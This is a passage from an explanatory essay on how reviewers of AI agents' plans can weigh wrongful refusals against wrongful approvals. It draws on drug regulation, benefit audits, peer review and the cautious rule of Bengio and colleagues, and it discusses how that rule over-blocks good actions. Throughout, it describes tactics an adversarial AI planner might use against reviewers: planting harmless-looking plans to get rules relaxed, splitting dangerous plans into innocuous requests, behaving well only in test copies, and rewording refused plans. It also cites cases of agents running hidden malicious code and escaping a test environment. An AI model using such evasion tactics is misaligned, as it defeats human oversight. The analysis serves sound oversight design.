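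Together, the four differences mostly favour a higher bar for AI plans than for drugs that do comparable amounts of good and harm. The ease of redrafting probably matters most in ordinary work, because it applies even when the AI is perfectly honest. A strict reviewer loses little as long as they refuse quickly and give reasons.

### Blocking whatever a plausible theory calls dangerous

Some researchers have proposed a much stricter rule. The reviewer would consider several theories of how the world works and refuse an action if it is too dangerous under any plausible one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out when such a rule can guarantee safety.

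They compare the reviewer to a committee whose members hold different theories, all consistent with the evidence so far. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the right member may be outvoted. If it always uses the highest risk estimate any member gives, it can't underestimate the risk, because the right member's estimate is never higher than the one it uses.

Members with absurd theories would block every action, so the rule needs a way to exclude implausible theories. The reviewer gives each theory a starting probability and updates it as evidence comes in. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. An action goes ahead only if every theory kept puts the chance of harm below a set limit. A smaller α keeps more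 theories and makes the rule more cautious.

Suppose there are four theories about a proposed action, and the limit on the chance of harm is 10 per cent.

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 5% |
| D | 5% | 60% |

With α at 0.2, the reviewer keeps only theories A and B. Theory C drops out because its 10 per cent is less than a fifth of the combined 95 per cent for A, B and C. The remaining theories predict at most a 2 per cent chance of harm, so the reviewer allows the action. With α at 0.04, the reviewer keeps all four theories. Theory D predicts a 60 per cent chance of harm, so the reviewer blocks the action.

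Averaged over all four theories, the chance of harm is only 4.6 per cent. By the simple rule, an action with that risk is worth approving unless the harm would be more than about 21 times as large as the benefit. The cautious rule would therefore be a mistake here for ordinary actions but right for a possible catastrophe. It doesn't distinguish between the two because it depends only on the probability of harm, not the benefit. A reviewer could allow for the benefit by setting a different limit for each kind of action.

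Bengio and colleagues proved that the true theory will probably never leave the reviewer's list if α is small enough. For a 95 per cent chance of this, α must be less than a twentieth of the probability the reviewer gave the true theory at the start. The more theories there are, the smaller each one's share of the starting probability, and the more cautious the rule has to be. The guarantee also fails if the true theory wasn't among the candidates.

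One test of the rule used a simple game, run 10,000 times. An agent makes up to 25 choices among ten options whose average payoffs it doesn't know. If any payoff is above a threshold, the game "explodes" and the agent dies. There are 1,024 theories about the payoffs, all equally probable at first, so 95 per cent assurance needs an α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the rule blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned very little. When α was close to one, the rule blocked few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a rule that averages the theories' predictions. The averaging rule gives no guarantee, but no agent using it died when the limit on risk was low.

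The test exaggerates how much good the cautious rule blocks. In the game, the most rewarding options are also the most likely to explode, a design Bengio and colleagues chose to represent a conflict between profit and safety. Most good plans for a coding agent carry no unusual danger, so a cautious reviewer would give up less by refusing the dangerous ones. But there are also far more than 1,024 theories about what a real plan might do, and at least one plausible theory would probably predict disaster. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as their first open problem, since simple theories that fit all the evidence may still wrongly predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a human mentor could help by demonstrating safe behaviour, but they give no limit on how much good the rule might block.

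The game also treats doing nothing as safe. If the rule blocks all ten options, the game ends and the agent keeps what it has earned. A hospital that refuses an AI's treatment plan still has a sick patient, and there may be a plausible theory on which the patient will die without the plan. Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle applies here too. To use the rule on such a plan, the reviewer would have to estimate, under each theory, how much harm the plan would do compared with the next-best alternative.

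## How a reviewer can find and reduce wrongful rejections

Bengio and colleagues could limit how often their cautious rule approves something dangerous, but not how much good it blocks. A reviewer can estimate that loss by re-examining some of the refusals. Some American benefit agencies already do this, and much of their method would work for AI plans if the reviewer keeps in mind that the planner may try to exploit the method.

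### Re-examining a random sample

In the United States, state agencies decide who gets unemployment benefits. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains how investigators check those decisions. Each year, every state randomly samples 150 denials based on the worker's past earnings, 150 based on why the worker left the job, and 150 based on later rules such as the duty to look for work. Investigators then rebuild each case, going back to workers and employers where they can. They do the same for a sample of payments, so the programme measures both wrongful denials and wrongful payments.

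*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for a workers' advocacy group that uses the department's data, reports that between 9 and 19 per cent of all denials over the past ten years were wrong. In 2023 investigators judged 11 per cent of denials for low earnings to be wrong nationally, 26 per cent in California and 35 per cent in Georgia. Incorrect wage records accounted for 98 per cent of these errors in Georgia. More lenient officials would make the same mistakes if the records were wrong, so Georgia would gain more from correcting the records than from relaxing its standard. Better records would also help prevent wrongful payments, because the wages on file were right in only half of the paid claims that investigators checked there.

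The same method works on private companies. Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans for older and disabled Americans that require doctors to get permission for some treatments. Insurers can profit by refusing, so it matters that outside experts check their decisions. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes such a check of 250 refusals from one week in June 2019, and estimates that 13 per cent of such refusals had met Medicare's rules. The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* gives the projected total as 1,631 wrongful refusals that week, or nearly 85,000 over a year at the same rate. Some insurers had insisted on an X-ray before a more advanced scan, and others had asked for documents that were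 already in the file.

Careful checking is expensive, and even the benefit investigators skip steps. According to their 2024 figures, they had no interview with the worker in more than half of the low-earnings cases.

An adversarial planner gains nothing directly from an audit that only measures wrongful rejections, because the refused plans stay refused. But it could submit harmless plans that look dangerous, so that the auditor finds many wrongful rejections and the reviewer relaxes the rule. The planner could then submit a harmful plan that looks like the harmless ones. Before relaxing the rule, the reviewer should therefore look for a better way to tell harmful plans from harmless ones.

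### What a sample of 50 can show

Suppose a reviewer refused 500 plans last year. An auditor re-examines 50 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 10 were good. The best estimate is that 20 per cent of the refusals were wrong, or about 100 of the 500. If p is the share found to be wrong, n the size of the sample and N the number of refusals, then

standard error = √[ p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ]

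The second fraction allows for the auditor having already checked a tenth of all the refusals. The standard error here is 5.4 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 10.5 points, so the true rate is probably between 9 and 31 per cent, or about 47 to 153 good plans.

That is precise enough to refute a reviewer's claim that nearly all refusals are right, but not to show whether a small change in the rule has helped. To halve the margin of error, the auditor would have to re-examine about 155 plans.

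The margin-of-error formula fails when auditors find very few errors. An example report from the U.S. Department of Labor gives an imaginary state a wrongful-denial rate of 0.76 per cent, plus or minus 1.48 points, a range that extends below zero. That rate matches one error in 131 cases, for which an exact calculation puts the upper limit at about 4 per cent.

A bigger sample doesn't correct the auditor's mistakes. Suppose the auditor misjudges one plan in ten, whether the plan is good or bad. If 12.5 per cent of the refused plans were good, the auditor would recognise nine tenths of those, wrongly count a tenth of the bad ones as good, and report that 20 per cent were good.

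A count of refusals also doesn't show how much each one mattered. If one of the 500 plans was worth more than all the others together, a random sample of 50 has a one in ten chance of including it. An auditor can reduce this problem by sampling high-value refusals more heavily and adjusting the totals to correct for the uneven sampling.

### Finding out what refused plans would have done

An audit replaces one judgement with a more careful one. Sometimes a reviewer can do better and see what would have happened.

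Refused changes to computer programs are the easiest to check, because the reviewer can run them on a copy of the system for very little money. A copy of a hospital or a power grid costs far more and includes only what its builders thought of. The case for simulation rests more on reasoning than on any regime's record, and it is weaker for an adversarial planner, which can behave well during the test if it recognises the copy. The reviewer can limit this problem by testing a fixed list of steps and later allowing only those steps, but this does not work for an agent that decides what to do as it goes along. The copy also has to be properly sealed, unlike the test environment from which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

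A reviewer can let a few refused plans go ahead at random and see how they turn out. This would end the one-sided feedback in the earlier example, where the reviewer kept refusing type A proposals on a record of one success in five, although 60 per cent of them were good. If that reviewer let five of the 50 refused each year go ahead, the record would on average reach 13 successes in 25 by the end of the fourth year, and approvals would start again. On average, eight of the 20 proposals released in that time would be bad.

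Lenders face the same difficulty, because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In 2003 John Banasik, Jonathan Crook and Lyn Thomas studied data from a lender that had accepted almost everyone. A scoring rule trained only on the applicants the lender would have accepted at its usual cut-off did about as well as one trained on all of them. But the stricter they made the cut-off, the worse the rule predicted for applicants in general, and the more the lender would have overestimated its accuracy. Strict reviewers therefore have the most to learn from random release.

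Random release is dangerous with an adversarial planner, because a refused plan that is harmful is as likely to be released as a good one. If a reviewer refuses 20 harmful plans and gives each a one-in-ten chance of release, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one gets through. The reviewer should use random release only where the worst possible plan could do little damage, and judge that from what the plan can reach, not from how the planner describes it.

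Checking whether refused proposals are later approved elsewhere costs less, but the results are easy to misread. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* followed 331 papers that one journal had rejected and found 243 of them later in 84 other journals. Other editors may have had lower standards, so this doesn't show that 73 per cent of the rejections were wrong. In *Outcome of Manuscripts Rejected From Intensive Care Medicine*, only 2.6 per cent of the rejected papers gained more than five citations in about a year, against 73 per cent of those the journal had published. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* used a fairer comparison, setting each rejected paper against the typical paper in the journal that eventually took it, and found that the rejected papers gained only 40 per cent as many citations. Most of these refusals seem to have been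 sound, though averages like these can hide the few excellent papers that editors miss.

Reviewers of AI plans can similarly check what users do after a rejection. Some users do the job by hand, and their results show whether the plan was good.

### Matching the bar and the permission to the stakes

Lowering a single standard for all plans reduces wrongful rejections but lets more bad plans through. A standard that varies with the stakes can reduce the total harm from both errors, as it did in the earlier example of 1,000 plans. The reviewer then has to sort the plans, and an adversarial planner will try to get a dangerous one into the group with the lower standard. It might also split a dangerous plan into requests that each look harmless alone, such as reading a list of customers, compressing a file and sending an email. The reviewer therefore has to consider what a planner's requests do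 together.

Staged permission lets a plan start small and grow if the results are good. A mistaken approval then does less harm, so the reviewer can set a lower bar at the start and refuse fewer good plans. However, good plans take longer to reach full size, and someone has to monitor them. Accelerated approval of drugs showed how important it is to stop failures quickly. Permission that expires unless the results are good avoids long fights over withdrawal.

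Good early results are much weaker evidence when the planner is adversarial, because it can behave well until it reaches a stage where it can do serious damage. Stages still help if each one limits the damage that any plan could do.

Deadlines reduce delay, but they don't help reviewers tell good plans from bad ones. If a plan goes ahead when its deadline passes, as a new drug could before 1962, an adversarial planner can submit hundreds of plans at once and wait for the reviewer to fall behind. If late plans are rejected automatically instead, the same tactic causes wrongful rejections of other people's plans. Passing late cases to another reviewer avoids both problems but requires more staff.

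### Trying again

Written reasons for a rejection help an honest planner redraft and make the reviewer's own mistakes easier to spot. They should explain what is wrong with the plan without revealing how the reviewer noticed, because an adversarial planner could use that to hide the problem better.

Each extra attempt gives a bad plan another chance to pass, even if the planner learns nothing. Suppose a bad plan has a 5 per cent chance of passing each review and the reviews are independent. Its chance of failing 20 times in a row is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so it has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once. The table compares this plan with a good plan that passes 60 per cent of the time.

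| Tries allowed | Good plan passes at least once | Bad plan passes at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 3 | 94% | 14% |
| 5 | 99% | 23% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 64% |

Most good plans would pass within three tries. Further tries would mainly help bad plans pass, so a limit is worth having even though 6 per cent of good plans would fail all three.

Real reviews aren't fully independent. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23 per cent of them (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). A paper rejected by one committee had a 15 per cent chance of acceptance by the other, compared with about 23 per cent for papers in general. One rejection was therefore only modest evidence that the next committee would also reject the paper, and an author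 could reasonably try again.

A shared record of refusals changes how strongly a pass indicates that a plan is good. Suppose that 80 per cent of plans are good, the planner keeps submitting the same plan, and the chances of passing are those in the table.

| Record | Chance that the plan is good |
|---|---|
| Passed first time | 98% |
| Refused once, then passed | 95% |
| Refused twice, then passed | 89% |
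| Refused three times, then passed | 78% |

If the approval bar is 83 per cent, as in the example of 1,000 plans, a reviewer who knows a plan's history should ignore a pass on the fourth try, while one who doesn't will treat the plan as 98 per cent likely to be good. Reviewers can therefore use the record to decide how many tries to allow. They should give the record less weight if the planner has fixed the fault, because otherwise they will punish people for improving their plans.

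An adversarial planner can get around both the limit and the record by rewording the plan or submitting it under another name, so reviewers need to match plans by what the plans would do and share the record with everyone who might receive the next version.

The reviewer can also control the repeat attempts. In 2025 Aryan Bhatt and colleagues tested this on 257 system administration tasks, with an AI agent that was trying to run malicious code unnoticed. When an action looked suspicious, their system had the agent produce several more versions of it without knowing about the earlier ones. The best variant of the system also checked the agent's previous steps. It cut the attacks' success rate from 58 to 7 per cent, while an honest agent lost about 5 per cent of its performance. The researchers built the attacker themselves, so a real one might do better, but this is rare evidence that a method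 can keep most good work while stopping most bad work.

### Appeals and other people's approvals

An appeal gives a refused plan one more try, with a different reviewer. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, sending every refusal to a second reviewer, equally strict and fully independent, would take 518 extra reviews and raise the net gain from 470 to 652, more than the loose reviewer's 620. If the planner also slipped in five harmful plans, 1.8 of them would get through on average instead of one, and appeals would stop being worthwhile once each harmful plan did more than about 230 units of harm. Appeals also help less if the second reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the first, as two copies of the same model would.

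NeurIPS applied a rule like this to the papers in its experiment, accepting any that either committee wanted unless somebody found a fatal flaw. That let in 92 papers that the conference would otherwise have rejected. Fatal flaws kept out four others that one committee had accepted. Some authors seem to have valued the second chance, since those whose papers went to only one committee were 45 per cent more likely to withdraw after seeing their first reviews.

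People appeal only refusals, so appeals alone can't correct a wrongful approval. Appeals reduce both kinds of error only if the second reviewer is more careful, has better evidence or can also call back approvals.

The success rate of appeals is a poor guide to how often refusals are wrong. The HHS Office of Inspector General had earlier found that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 75 per cent of the refusals that patients and doctors appealed between 2014 and 2016, although the random sample suggested that only 13 per cent of refusals were wrong. Few people appeal, and those who do mostly have a strong case. In 2018 the insurers refused 1.5 million requests for permission and reversed 86,193 of those refusals on appeal. If 13 per cent of the refusals were wrong, or about 195,000, appeals corrected fewer than half of them.

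An AI planner could appeal every refusal without any effort, and then the reviewer couldn't tell from the appeals which cases were strong. It would be better to let the person who wanted the plan decide whether to appeal.

A regime can also accept another body's approval. Since January 2024 Britain's drug regulator has offered a review as short as 60 days for medicines already approved by certain foreign regulators, including the FDA. This reduces duplicated work and delay. The danger is that an applicant needs to convince only the least strict body on the list. If a bad drug has a 5 per cent chance of approval by each of six independent regulators, and any one approval is enough everywhere, its chance of approval rises to 26 per cent. Firms were selling thalidomide in West Germany and Britain while the FDA had not approved it, so a rule that accepted either country's judgement would have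 let it into American pharmacies.

Britain limits the risk of relying on other regulators' approvals by choosing which regulators to trust and keeping the right to refuse. An adversarial AI planner would look for the weakest reviewer, so a reviewer who accepts other reviewers' approvals should also see their refusals.

### Counting both errors

Published counts of both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections let outsiders see whether a reviewer is making fewer mistakes or reducing one kind by making more of the other. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management* page links to yearly tables of overpayments and wrongful denials for every state, which let O'Rourke compare Georgia with California.

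SNAP, the American food aid programme, also measures both errors, but Congress has attached a large penalty to only one. The payment error rate covers households that receive the wrong amount, and USDA (2026) put it at 10.62 per cent for the 2025 financial year. From October 2027, states will have to pay up to 15 per cent of the cost of benefits, depending on that rate. Wrongful refusals don't count towards it, and FRAC (2026), which campaigns against hunger, points out that a state that refused every applicant would have a payment error rate of zero.

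Corinth (2026) shows in *Paying for Payment Errors* that a state lowers its payment error rate whenever it enrols a household whose expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. If the current rate is 10 per cent, enrolling a pensioner on a fixed income with an expected error of 2 per cent lowers the rate, while enrolling a family with irregular wages and an expected error of 20 per cent raises it, even if the family is entitled to help. Officials therefore have a reason to avoid people whose circumstances are hard to check. A team that lost pay only for approving harmful AI plans would have a similar reason to avoid approving unfamiliar ones.

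It isn't clear that states have acted on this incentive. The number of households on SNAP fell by about 10 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, but Corinth found no link between how strong a state's incentive was and how far its numbers fell. The same law also tightened work requirements, which could explain part of the national decline.

Counts of wrongful refusals can also be misleading. The official error rate for refusals and terminations, 43.81 per cent in 2024, includes procedural errors such as unclear letters and late notices, but FRAC treats it as the share of people whom states wrongly turned away or cut off. In 2023 the rate was 44.5 per cent, while the decision itself was wrong in 17 per cent of cases, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. The 17 per cent figure leaves out some people who lost out, because an applicant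 who can't reach a caseworker for an interview counts as correctly refused.

Published counts of an AI reviewer's wrongful approvals would also leave out harmful plans that nobody noticed, and an adversarial planner would try to hide the harm in its plans. A company can check for this by planting harmful plans of its own and publishing how many its reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with the dangerous command in its coding study. It should keep the details of the missed plans private, since a planner could copy them.
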